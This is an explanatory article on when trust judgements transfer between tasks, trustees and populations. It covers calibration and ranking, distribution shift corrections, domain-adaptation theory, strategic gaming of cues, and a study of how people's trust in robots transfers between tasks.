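# Transfer of trust judgements across domains: when they generalise and when they fail

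## What a trust judgement is and what it means for it to transfer

A trust judgement is an estimate, often a probability, that a person, machine or source of information will do a given task well or tell the truth about a given subject, or that a single answer is correct. People form such judgements about babysitters, news sites and navigation apps. Computer programs do too. A fraud filter scores sellers, and an error detector, which is a model that has learned to predict whether its own or another model's answer is correct, scores answers. A judgement transfers when whoever learned it in one setting uses it in another. This can greatly reduce the experience needed in the new setting, but it can also lead to serious mistakes. Research on when it fails comes from philosophy, psychology, robotics, network security and machine learning.

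### Trustor, trustee and task

Most philosophers analyse trust as a relation with three terms: a trustor trusts a trustee to do something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* takes the formula "A trusts B to do X" from the political theorist Russell Hardin. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives the example of a neighbour you might trust to water a plant while you are away but not to look after your daughter. Psychologists hold much the same view. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) ties each judgement to a particular task, context and time. Philosophers and psychologists also agree that trust is an attitude of the trustor, while trustworthiness is a property of the trustee, according to the review *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025).

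A minority of philosophers think the two-term form, A trusts B, is more basic. Paul Faulkner argues from infants, who trust their mothers without any thought of a task. Domenicucci and Holton argue from love, since hardly anyone would analyse Antony's love for Cleopatra as love for her in some particular respect. The dispute matters for transfer because, if the task is always part of trust, going from trusting someone with the plant to trusting them with the daughter is an inference that needs a premise about what the two jobs have in common. If confidence in the person comes first, it covers the daughter by default, and withholding it needs a reason. Infants probably do trust in the two-term way. But without a task there is no success or failure to count, so the three-term form is the useful one for asking whether a judgement was right.

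A trustee can fail at a task because they lack the skill or the willingness to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists competence and commitment as separate conditions of trustworthiness. *How should an AI trust its human teammates?*, a study in which the machine is the trustor, also separates whether a person can do a task from whether they will. A widely used scheme by Mayer and colleagues, on which Schlicker and colleagues build, divides willingness further into benevolence (wanting good for the trustor) and integrity (keeping to principles the trustor accepts). When the task is to report something truthfully, willingness is mostly a matter of honesty.

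There is no reason to expect judgements of competence and honesty to transfer equally well. A mechanic's skill with brakes is weak evidence of skill with paint, but one who doesn't pad the bill for brakes probably doesn't pad it for paint either. This is common sense rather than an experimental result, and some of the most relevant experiments cannot test it because they assume honesty. *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2019) examined how people's trust in a robot transfers between tasks, but it assumed that robots do not deceive on purpose and studied only belief in the robot's competence.

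### Trusting and relying

Reliance is the act of depending on a trustee. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, describe trust as a subjective perception and reliance as observable behaviour, and note that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it much. Conversely, Schlicker and colleagues note that someone with a high degree of trust may still do the job alone if the risks look large.

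The same trust judgement can justify reliance in one case and not in another, because the possible gains and losses differ. Suppose that relying on a trustee gains *g* if the trustee succeeds and loses *l* if the trustee fails, and that not relying gains and loses nothing. If the probability of success is *p*, relying gives a net gain on average when *pg* is greater than (1 − *p*)*l*, or when *p* is greater than *l*/(*g* + *l*). If gain and loss are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If the loss is nine times the gain, it is 0.9. A trust judgement of 0.8 is therefore high enough for reliance in the first case but too low in the second. Easy checking also lowers the threshold, because it catches failures before they do much harm.

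This makes changes in reliance hard to interpret. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people read three AI advisors' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. They then imagined using the same advisors for new tasks in three roles: giving advice, drafting a message that the participant would check, and acting in the participant's place. For each role they could pick one advisor or none. They picked none in 12% of choices about advice and 38% of choices about acting. They may have thought the advisors less capable of acting than of advising, or they may have thought them equally capable but feared a mistake more when the advisor acted for them. These hypothetical choices fit both explanations, so a drop in reliance on a new task is not enough to show that trust has failed to transfer.

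A trust judgement is a belief that someone or something, even a shelf, will prove reliable. It is close to what Paul Faulkner calls predictive trust, which combines such a belief with actual reliance. Many philosophers mean more than this by trust. For Annette Baier, trusting someone means counting on their goodwill, and for Katherine Hawley, it means counting on a commitment they have made. On both views, someone you trust can betray you, whereas you can only be disappointed when a shelf gives way. Karen Jones reserves trust for agents, though she allows artificial ones, and *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) finds it unclear what trusting an AI would mean beyond relying on it.

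### New task, new trustee, new population

The word transfer covers three different moves, and evidence about one of them is often poor evidence about the others.

The trustee may stay the same while the task changes, as when a mechanic who has looked after your brakes for years offers to respray the car. The robot study by Soh and colleagues is one example. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) is another. It reports an experiment in which 240 people worked with one simulated AI assistant on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures.

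Or the task may stay the same while the trustee changes, as when a mechanic retires and a stranger takes over the garage. You might carry over your expectations about garages, or rely on the old mechanic's recommendation of her successor. Researchers in network security have formalised trust by recommendation as conditional transitivity. In *LLM4Trust*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain that if *u* trusts *k* and *k* trusts *v*, then *u* may trust *v* to some extent, provided certain conditions hold. Distrust can spread to new trustees without any such chain. Biswas and colleagues describe work by Richardson and colleagues in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use other, unrelated ones.

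In the remaining case, a method of judging moves to a new population. For example, a teacher who has learned to tell pupils' own essays from copied ones might change schools. She brings no opinions of the new pupils, only a rule for judging an essay's author from what she can see in the essay. A machine-learned trust model transfers in the same way when it is used on a new platform.

### Cues, domains and two marketplaces

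Such a rule uses cues, the observable features from which a trustor infers trustworthiness, such as past success, the age of an account, a confident tone or a certificate. Schlicker and colleagues separate how relevant a cue is from how heavily a trustor weighs it, and the two can differ widely. A system's measured performance on the task is a more relevant cue than the popularity of its brand. A humanlike appearance tends to raise trust, but a designer can give one to any system, however bad. *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) calls such cues "prominent irrelevant trustworthiness cues".

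The training domain is the setting where a trustor learns how well its cues predict trustworthiness, and the new domain is the setting where it reuses the judgement. Machine-learning researchers usually call these the source domain and the target domain. Suppose an assistant program helps its owner shop on an online marketplace. It has learned from past orders that sellers with long account histories are reliable, meaning that their goods arrive and match the description. Its owner then starts using it on another marketplace. The assistant is the trustor, each seller is a trustee, delivering goods as described is the task, and account age is the cue.

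Account age may have distinguished reliable sellers on the first site only because that site closed the accounts of cheats. It looks exactly the same on the second site, which makes it tempting to reuse, but old accounts may be rarer there, reliable sellers may be scarcer, or fraudsters may buy old accounts. Each of these changes would harm the assistant's judgement in a different way.

### Ranking and calibration

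Ranking is how well a judgement puts trustworthy cases above untrustworthy ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen trustworthy case scores higher than a randomly chosen untrustworthy one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the cases that a well-calibrated trustor puts at 0.8, about 80% prove trustworthy.

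The teacher can keep one of these and lose the other. In the invented cases below, she reads six essays at each school and states the probability that each is the pupil's own work. She gives the same six probabilities at both schools to keep the comparison simple.

| Essay | Stated probability of own work | Old school: own work? | New school: own work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | yes | yes |
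| B | 0.85 | yes | no |
| C | 0.75 | yes | yes |
| D | 0.65 | no | no |
| E | 0.50 | yes | no |
| F | 0.30 | no | no |
| Average, or share of own work | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| AUROC | | 0.875 | 0.875 |

At the old school four honest essays and two copied ones make eight pairs, and she has seven in the right order; the exception is D, which she put above E. At the new school there are again eight pairs and again one mistake, B above C. Her ranking has survived. Her probabilities have not: they average 0.67 at both schools, which was the true share of honest work at the old one and is twice the true share at the new one. (Six essays are too few for a proper test of calibration, which would group many essays with similar probabilities, but a mismatch in the averages is the simplest sign of trouble.)

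Whether this is a problem depends on how she uses the numbers. If she only wants to question the students who wrote the two most doubtful essays, she needs only the order of the numbers, and at the new school those two essays, E and F, are both copied. If she accepts every essay above 0.6 without questioning anyone, one of the four she accepts is copied at the old school, and two of the four are copied at the new one.

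Real data show the same split between ranking and calibration. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) examined a standard severity score that predicts deaths in hospital. The score had a noticeably better AUROC for African American patients than for Caucasian patients, but it was badly miscalibrated for African American patients and hardly miscalibrated for Caucasian patients. That study concerns medical prediction, but *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) is closer to trust. It found that models estimating whether a security filter's decisions are correct can still rank those decisions usefully on unfamiliar datasets while their calibration gets worse.

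Ranking does not always transfer. AUROC compares cases drawn from the whole pool, so it depends on which groups are in the pool and in what proportions. In *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) construct a score that orders cases perfectly within each group but places every member of one group above every member of the next. If half the cases in each group are positive, AUROC falls from 1 on any single group to 0.75 on an even mix of two and about 0.67 on an even mix of three, although nothing within any group has changed.

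Movahhedrad and colleagues also found this problem outside constructed scores. They compared 35 methods of scoring a language model's uncertainty about its own answers. In 66 comparisons, one method beat another on each of four tasks but lost to it on some mixture of the four.

### What the different fields measure

Few experiments test the transfer of trust directly, and the evidence comes from several research fields that measure different things. Soh and colleagues asked participants to rate on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that the robot could do a named task successfully. Park and colleagues recorded choices between advisors. Biswas and colleagues measured beliefs, trust and decisions separately, which is rarer. On every trial, they asked participants to rate from 0 to 100 their belief that the AI's next answer would be right, give two trust ratings from 1 to 5, and decide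 whether to let the AI answer.

Network researchers work with a trust graph, whose nodes are people or devices and whose links record who trusts whom and how much. Wang and colleagues state the problem as predicting the trust between two members whose link is missing. A prediction is correct if it matches how much one member actually trusts the other, so if everyone in the network trusts a swindler, the most accurate model will predict trust in the swindler. Studies of error detectors instead compare each score with whether the answer was correct, so human attitudes play no part in the measurement.

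The same word can therefore describe findings that are not comparable. When an error detector's AUROC drops on a new subject, the detector is worse at telling right answers from wrong ones there. A drop in people's ratings of a robot on a new task may be correct, because the robot may be worse at that task. The ratings alone cannot show whether it is. Raees and Papangelis make a related criticism of research on AI advice, that measures of trust do not show whether people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Their search returned 729 results, of which 22 papers met their criteria and measured this objectively.

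## What changes between domains, and which changes can be corrected

For every past order, the shopping assistant has a cue *x* (whether the seller had a long account history) and an outcome *y* (whether the seller proved reliable). What it can learn from these orders is how often each combination of cue and outcome occurs, which is the joint probability P(*x*, *y*). There are two ways to split this probability, and *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that predicts students' answers, uses them to define the main kinds of shift:

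P(*x*, *y*) = P(*y* | *x*) P(*x*) = P(*x* | *y*) P(*y*)

P(*x*) is how often each cue occurs, and P(*y*) is the base rate, the share of cases that are trustworthy. P(*y* | *x*) is the probability that a case is trustworthy given its cue, which is what a trustor wants to know. P(*x* | *y*) is how often each cue occurs among trustworthy cases and among untrustworthy ones.

Under covariate shift, P(*x*) changes and P(*y* | *x*) stays the same. Suppose a navigation app gives good directions on main roads and poor ones on forest tracks. A driver who moves to the country drives on more forest tracks, but the app's directions for each kind of road are as good as before.

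Under base-rate shift, P(*y*) changes and P(*x* | *y*) stays the same. This happens when the teacher moves to a school where more pupils copy, provided that copied and honest essays each look as they did at the old school.

Under cue-meaning shift, P(*y* | *x*) changes. For example, a confident tone may be good evidence of knowledge among colleagues who readily admit doubt, but no evidence among salespeople. The strict definition also holds P(*x*) fixed, which here means that the salespeople sound confident as often as the colleagues. However, both distributions can change at once.

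A base-rate shift also changes P(*y* | *x*), because any given essay is more likely to be a copy where copying is common. But the new base rate alone accounts for that change. After a cue-meaning shift, the trustor has to relearn what the cue indicates. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* calls this perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, since P(*y* | *x*) is what a predictive model tries to estimate.

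Which shift to expect depends partly on whether the cue causes the outcome or the outcome causes the cue. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) links covariate shift to predicting effects from causes, and base-rate shift to predicting causes from effects. An epidemic is an example of base-rate shift, because more people are sick but the disease causes the same symptoms. By this reasoning, covariate shift is the more natural assumption when the cue is a training course that makes people competent, and base-rate shift is more natural when the cue is a long account history that sellers have kept by being reliable. If a hidden factor affects both cue and outcome, neither assumption holds. The two shifts can also happen one after the other. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies this combination because critics have found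 each assumption on its own too narrow for common tasks.

### Correcting for a new base rate

Suppose that 70% of sellers on the first marketplace are reliable, and that 80% of reliable sellers and 20% of unreliable ones have a long history. Out of 100 sellers, 56 reliable ones and 6 unreliable ones have a long history, so the probability that a seller with a long history is reliable is 56/62, or 0.90. Of the 38 sellers with a short history, 14 are reliable, so the probability for them is 0.37.

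On the second marketplace only 20% of sellers are reliable, but a long history is as common within each group as it was on the first. The new figures are easiest to work out in odds, the probability that a seller is reliable divided by the probability that they aren't. By Bayes' theorem, seeing a cue multiplies these odds by the cue's frequency among reliable sellers divided by its frequency among unreliable ones. For a long history this multiplier is 0.8/0.2 = 4 on both sites.

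- First marketplace: (0.7/0.3) × 4 = 9.33, a probability of 9.33/10.33 = 0.90.
- Second marketplace: (0.2/0.8) × 4 = 1, a probability of 1/2 = 0.50.

For a short history the multiplier is 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. The odds on the second marketplace are therefore 1/16, and the probability is 0.06.

The assistant can make this correction without knowing the multipliers. It takes the odds it would have given on the first marketplace, multiplies them by the new base-rate odds and divides by the old ones: 9.33 × 0.25/2.33 = 1. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, give the same rule for any number of classes. The correction multiplies every seller's odds by the same amount, so their order doesn't change. A base-rate shift can therefore make calibration worse without affecting the ranking, much as happened to the teacher with six essays.

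The rule assumes that reliable and unreliable sellers each look as they did before, and it needs the new base rate. The assistant can estimate that rate without placing an order. If a share *q* of the new sellers is reliable, the share with a long history should be 0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*). The assistant finds that 32% of the new sellers have a long history, so *q* = (0.32 − 0.2)/(0.8 − 0.2) = 0.20.

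Lipton and colleagues extend this calculation to the output of any classifier, even a biased or badly calibrated one. They measure on training data how often the classifier predicts each class for each true class, then work backwards from its predictions in the new domain to estimate how common each class is there. Every class in the new domain must have occurred in training, and the classifier's predictions must distinguish the classes. If long histories were equally common among reliable and unreliable sellers, the calculation would divide by zero. In their example, a pneumonia predictor is trained when 0.1% of patients have the disease, then flags 5% of patients in January. The true rate may well be even higher, because the predictor was trained when pneumonia was rare and so underestimates it in doubtful cases.

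Saerens and colleagues propose another method, which uses the probabilities themselves. It starts from the old base rate, corrects every probability, averages the corrected probabilities to get the next estimate of the base rate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. For the second marketplace, the estimates fall from 0.70 to 0.54, 0.42, 0.34, 0.29 and eventually 0.20.

They tested both methods on artificial data. A neural network was trained on two equally common classes, then classified test sets in which one class made up from 10% to 90% of cases. When that class made up 10%, the repeated correction estimated its share at 14.7% on average, and the method based on error rates estimated 18.1%. Both estimates erred towards the 50% share in the training data. Even so, the repeated correction raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% possible with the true base rate.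 When the base rate had not changed, correcting for it barely affected accuracy (87.0% before and 86.9% after).

### What unlabelled cases cannot reveal

Now suppose instead that 70% of the second marketplace's sellers are still reliable, but most of the reliable ones are newcomers, and fraudsters have bought old accounts. Only 20% of reliable sellers have a long history, compared with 60% of unreliable ones. The share of all sellers with a long history is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32, the same as before. A covariate shift could also produce 32%.

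| | First marketplace | New base rate only | Covariate shift only | Cue reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sellers with a long history | 62% | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| Reliable sellers | 70% | 20% | 54% | 70% |
| Probability of reliability, long history | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| Probability of reliability, short history | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| AUROC of ranking long above short | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
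| Errors if the assistant trusts only long histories | 20% | 20% | 28% | 74% |

An assistant that sees only account histories cannot tell which of the three new marketplaces it is on. A long history raises the probability that a seller is reliable from 0.06 to 0.50 if only the base rate has fallen, but lowers it from 0.82 to 0.44 if the cue has reversed. Using the base-rate correction, the assistant would estimate in both cases that 20% of sellers are reliable. Where the cue has reversed, it would give short-history sellers a 0.06 probability of being reliable, when 82% of them are.

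The assistant needs orders whose results it knows to tell these two marketplaces apart. It may not need many, because an order from a short-history seller is 14 times as likely to go well in the marketplace where the cue has reversed as in the one where the base rate has fallen.

Unlabelled cases can still rule out some explanations. If fewer than 20% or more than 80% of the new sellers had long histories, no base rate could explain it. Several cues allow a stricter test. Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the training cases to match the estimated base rate, then comparing their whole mix of cues with the mix in the new domain. A clear mismatch means that something besides the base rate has changed, but a match is much weaker evidence because a cue-meaning shift can leave the mix unchanged.

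This limit applies to every method. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, consider any procedure that learns from labelled cases in the training domain and unlabelled cases in the new one. They construct two possible new domains with the same unlabelled cases and opposite labels. Any procedure's error rates on the two add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time on one of them. Assuming covariate shift, meaning that cues have kept their meaning, doesn't help, because in their construction no cue value from the new domain occurred in training and either set of labels is consistent with that assumption.

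### Importance weighting

Importance weighting is the standard correction for covariate shift. Suppose the assistant plans to trust only sellers with long histories and wants to know how often it will be wrong on the new marketplace. On the first one it was wrong about 20 sellers in every 100, namely 6 unreliable ones with long histories and 14 reliable ones with short histories. It can reuse these counts in two steps:

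1. For each cue value, divide its share in the new domain by its share in training. The weight is 0.32/0.62 = 0.52 for a long history and 0.68/0.38 = 1.79 for a short one.
2. Count each training case according to its weight. The expected number of errors is 6 × 0.52 + 14 × 1.79, or about 28 in 100.

This is the true error rate if the shift is a covariate shift. The method works because each training case occurs with probability P(*y* | *x*) P(*x*), and the weight replaces the old P(*x*) with the new one. If P(*y* | *x*) has not changed, the result is the joint probability in the new domain. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) gives the general derivation, which holds for any loss function. A learner can therefore also choose its model by minimising the weighted loss.

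However, weighting would not change the assistant's own probabilities. All sellers with long histories have the same weight, so the proportion of them who are reliable stays at 0.90. Weighting changes a model when the model is too simple for the facts. If the assistant had to give every seller the same probability, weighting would move it from 0.70 to 0.54. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) proves more generally that, for a large set of problems, ordinary unweighted fitting is the best possible method up to a constant factor when the model can represent the true relation between cue and outcome.

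Importance weights also have little effect on many neural networks. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) reports experiments with weight ratios as extreme as 256 to 1. Weighting had a strong effect early in training, but after long enough training the result was usually indistinguishable from that of an unweighted network. Penalising large network parameters restored part of the effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports similar findings from a smaller series of experiments. A designer who adds importance weights to a neural trust model should therefore check whether they change the trained model's behaviour.

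Importance weighting also requires overlap, which means that every cue value in the new domain must occur in the training data. *Stratified Learning* (2021) states this condition and warns that large weights can make predictions unreliable. If only 2 of 100 training sellers had short histories and 68% of the new ones do, each of the two would get a weight of 34. Together they would account for about two thirds of the total weight, even if they were unusual.

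One remedy is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1. The square root, for instance, reduces a weight of 34 to about 5.8. Kimura and Hino describe the trade-off as accepting some bias in return for stability. No single power is right in every case. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) lists the size of the shift, the noise in the data and the faults of the model among the things the right power depends on, and the learner usually knows none of them. The weights are also estimates. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much earlier theory assumes either that the weights have an upper limit or that the learner knows them exactly. If the shift concerns a feature unrelated to reliability, such as the colour of a seller's logo, weighting only adds noise. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate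 Shift* (2026) describes a trade-off between this noise and the bias that comes from ignoring a shift that matters.

The most serious danger is that P(*y* | *x*) has changed after all. Ben-David and colleagues give two examples that can be adapted to the marketplace. Suppose training sellers are spread evenly over sales volumes from 0 to 100, and only those between 70 and 90 are unreliable. The assistant can only pick a cutoff and trust sellers below it. Its best choice is 70, which is wrong only about the top tenth. On the new marketplace, every seller has a volume above 90. If these sellers are reliable, as they were in training, the cutoff of 70 is wrong about all of them, while weighting moves the cutoff to 100 and gets them all right. If they are unreliable, the results are reversed. The assistant has the same data in both cases, so it cannot tell which cutoff to use.

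### A bound on error in the new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a limit on how badly a rule can do after a move. For a rule *h* that sorts cases into trustworthy and untrustworthy, and leaving out an allowance for limited sample size,

error of *h* in new domain ≤ error of *h* in training domain + ½*d* + λ

The first term is how often the rule is wrong in training, and labelled training cases give it directly.

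The term ½*d* measures how much the cues differ between the two domains. It is the largest difference between the domains in how often any two rules the learner could have chosen disagree. With one yes-or-no cue, the assistant has four rules: trust everyone, no one, only sellers with long histories, or only sellers with short ones. "Trust everyone" and "trust only long histories" disagree about the short-history sellers, who make up 38% of the first marketplace and 68% of the second, so ½*d* is 0.30. A learner can estimate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell training cases from new ones. The better the classifier does, the larger the divergence.

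The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single available rule can achieve across the two domains. When it is large, no available rule has a low error in both. If only the base rate has fallen, the best joint rule is to trust long histories, and λ is 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.40. It would also be 0.40 if nothing had changed, because account history is an imperfect cue even on the first marketplace. If the cue has reversed, trusting long histories gives a combined error of 0.20 + 0.74 = 0.94. The best joint rule is then to trust everyone, which gives a λ of 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60.

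When a cue reverses its meaning, λ grows but the training error and ½*d* stay the same, so a trustor who measures only how different the new cases look will miss the reversal. Computing λ requires labels from the new domain.

The bound is too loose to predict actual error rates here. It allows an error of 0.90 when only the base rate has fallen (the true figure is 0.20), and 1.10 when the cue has reversed, which is no limit because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The bound is useful for identifying which quantities must be small. *A theory of learning from different domains* shows that transfer works when ½*d* and λ are both small and the rule did well in training. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* proves that covariate shift is not enough when only one of ½*d* and λ is small.

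A popular way to build transferable models is to transform the cues until the two domains look alike. This shrinks ½*d*, but it can leave λ large or make it larger. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) constructs a case where the transformed domains match and the training error is low, but the rule fails in the new domain because the classes look different there. It also proves that when the base rates differ, making the domains look alike conflicts with being accurate in both.

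Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, try to measure cue-meaning shift directly. They point out that earlier definitions fail when the new domain has cue values that never occurred in training. If no training seller had an eleven-year history, for example, there is no old meaning to compare with the new one. They therefore pair cases in one domain with nearby cases in the other, so eleven-year histories might be paired with ten-year ones, and measure how far the outcomes differ. This makes the shift well defined, but estimating it still requires labelled cases from both domains.

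### Why cues change their meaning

A shortcut cue predicts trustworthiness well in the training domain for a reason that does not hold elsewhere. For example, account age is a shortcut cue if it predicts trustworthiness only because the marketplace used for training closes the accounts of cheats.

Learners pick up shortcuts because they use whatever predicts best in training. Suppose the assistant must judge by either account history or buyers' photographs of the goods, and photographs give the right answer 75% of the time on any site. Account history is right 80% of the time on the first marketplace, so the assistant uses it. On a site where that cue has reversed, history is right only 26% of the time, while photographs are still right 75%. Testing the assistant on fresh orders from the first marketplace would not expose the mistake, since the shortcut works there. Chen and Xia tested their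 measure on ColoredMNIST, a standard image set that isolates this problem. The colour of a handwritten digit goes with its label in training but not in testing, while its shape remains informative.

Some related evidence comes from education. Students sometimes game tutoring software, for instance by clicking through hints to get the answer, and researchers train detectors to spot this. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* reports that Levin and colleagues found contemporary detectors had more trouble with newer data than classic detectors built from decision trees did. One possible explanation is that the contemporary detectors relied on shortcuts, but the finding alone does not establish this.

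Cues can also change because trustees respond to them. Once buyers favour long histories, an old account is worth money to a fraudster. *Strategic Classification* (2015) models this as a game in which one player designs a rule for classifying people and the other, who knows the rule, alters their own features if a better classification is worth more than the cost of altering them. Suppose half of the unreliable sellers who lack a long history on the first marketplace buy an old account. The share of unreliable sellers with a long history rises from 20% to 60%, and the probability that a seller with a long history is reliable falls from 0.90 to 56/74, or 0.76, even though no seller has become less honest.

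This has happened to a widely used cue for software. Programmers give stars to projects they like on the code-sharing site GitHub, and other programmers treat the stars as a sign of quality. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, describe a project that posed as a blockchain application and stole cryptocurrency from anyone who ran it. They suspect that at least 109 of its 111 stars were fake.

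The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats such cases as shifts caused by the use of a predictor. These shifts are hard to test for in advance. Fraudsters have little reason to buy old accounts until buyers reward account age, so a cue may pass every check before the assistant starts using it and fail afterwards. Retraining on the new data produces a new rule, which trustees may then respond to as well.

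Some responses leave the cue reliable. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) gives the example of job applicants who learn what an employer looks for. Some polish their résumés, and others put more work into open-source software. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) makes the same distinction between gaming, which changes only the features, and improvement, which also changes what they are meant to indicate. Similarly, a marketplace that rewarded long histories might lead some sellers to behave well enough to keep their accounts, and a long history would remain a good sign for those sellers.

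## How success or failure on one task changes trust on another

Correcting for a base-rate shift or a covariate shift requires a record of many past cases, such as a marketplace's old orders. People often have far fewer cases. Someone deciding whether to let a household robot carry a glass may only have watched it carry a plastic cup twice. They have to judge how strongly its success with the cup suggests that it can carry the glass.

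Some models of trust, such as Xu and Dudek's OPTIMo, use a single trust score for the robot, which rises after a success and falls after a failure, whatever the task. Soh and colleagues argue that such a score is adequate only when the tasks hardly vary. They propose instead a function that takes a description of a task and returns the person's trust in the robot for that task. Each success or failure changes the whole function, but most strongly for tasks that resemble the one the person saw.

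### Trust before and after two demonstrations

Soh and colleagues first ran an experiment to find out whether people's trust behaves like this. They recruited 32 people, with an average age of 24, through an online advertisement and flyers on a university campus. In the household part, a real robot with one arm picked up objects or found its way around a laboratory furnished like a studio apartment. In the driving part, participants wore a virtual-reality headset and sat in a simulated self-driving car, which parked or dealt with junctions and lane merges. Each part had 12 tasks and followed the same steps:

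1. Participants sorted the 12 tasks into four equal groups, by category (such as picking up objects or navigation) and by difficulty.
2. They rated their trust in the robot, from 1 to 7, for three of the tasks.
3. They watched the robot attempt two tasks from one group, and saw either two successes or two failures. They then rated how far they would trust it to repeat what they had seen.
4. They rated the original three tasks again.

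One of the three tasks matched the demonstrations in both category and difficulty, one matched only in category, and one matched only in difficulty. For example, a participant might watch the robot pick up an apple and a lemon, then rate its chances of picking up a glass cup, picking up a plastic cup (which most people thought easier) and following a person across the room.

After the demonstrations, trust ratings for household tasks in the same category as the demonstrated task differed from that task's rating by 0.28 points on average, compared with 1.78 points for tasks in the other category. The driving tasks showed a similar pattern. These differences don't prove transfer, because participants may have rated tasks in the same category alike from the start. The changes in ratings are better evidence. In both parts of the experiment, the demonstrations changed trust significantly more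 for tasks in the same category than for tasks in the other one.

Trust in tasks from the other category also changed, by a smaller amount that was still significantly above zero. Soh and colleagues conclude that trust transfers even between categories. But they define change as an absolute difference, so random variation in ratings would also produce an average above zero, and no group rated the tasks twice without seeing a demonstration. The evidence that trust transfers more within a category than between categories is therefore stronger than the evidence that it transfers between categories at all.

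The transfer of trust also depended on difficulty. People who had seen the robot succeed at a hard task tended to trust it with easier ones, but seeing it succeed at an easy task raised their trust in it on harder ones much less. In the driving part, the average gap between the demonstrated task and the tested one was 1.25 points when the tested task was easier and 2.43 when it was harder. For household tasks, the paper gives 2.0 for easier tasks and 0.5 for harder ones, but these numbers are probably swapped, because its text and figure show the opposite result. The tests' degrees of freedom imply that only about 16 people in each part contributed to this comparison.

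Soh and colleagues expected the reverse pattern for failure, with distrust spreading more readily to harder tasks than to easier ones. One participant wrote that a robot unable to get around a stationary object could hardly follow a moving one. The averages fit this prediction, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experimenters also kept the failures mild, having the robot miss its grasp or go to the wrong place, to avoid destroying trust altogether.

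Participants also filled in a standard questionnaire about their trust in the robot as a whole. Their answers correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in tasks of the same category and difficulty as the demonstrations, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in tasks of the other category. A single score therefore predicts trust much better for tasks like those a person has just seen than for others. However, participants had sorted the tasks by category and difficulty shortly before rating them, which may have encouraged them to rate by category.

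### A Gaussian-process model

In their first model, Soh and colleagues treat the person as a Bayesian learner. They assume that the robot has a level of ability *f*(*x*) at every task *x* and that the person doesn't know these levels. The model's five parts describe and update the person's beliefs about them.

The kernel *k*(*x*, *x*′) measures how similar two tasks are. Its value is exp(−*d*²), where *d* is the distance between the tasks in a three-dimensional space that the model learns from people's ratings. The kernel is 1 for identical tasks and near 0 for very different ones.

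Before any demonstration, the person's beliefs about the robot's ability levels follow a Gaussian process, so beliefs about any set of tasks have a joint normal distribution. Each task *x* has a prior mean *m*(*x*), and the covariance between two tasks is their kernel value. Under this prior, a robot that is good at one task is probably good at similar ones.

**Likelihood.** The probability of success at a task is Φ(*f*(*x*)/σ), where *f*(*x*) is ability at task *x*, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ sets how much luck affects the outcome. This is called a probit likelihood. An ability of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and if σ is 1, an ability of 1 gives 0.84.

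After each outcome, the model uses Bayes' theorem to give more weight to ability functions under which that outcome was likely. The resulting beliefs are no longer exactly Gaussian, so the model replaces them with the closest Gaussian process before the next outcome.

Predicted trust in a task is Φ(μ/√(σ² + *v*)), where μ and *v* are the current mean and variance of the person's beliefs about *f*(*x*). A larger *v* brings predicted trust closer to 0.5.

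(The printed formulas subtract *m*(*x*) inside Φ. Taken literally, this would cancel the prior mean or reverse its effect. The form given here follows the accompanying explanation, in which tasks that seem too hard for the robot have low prior means.)

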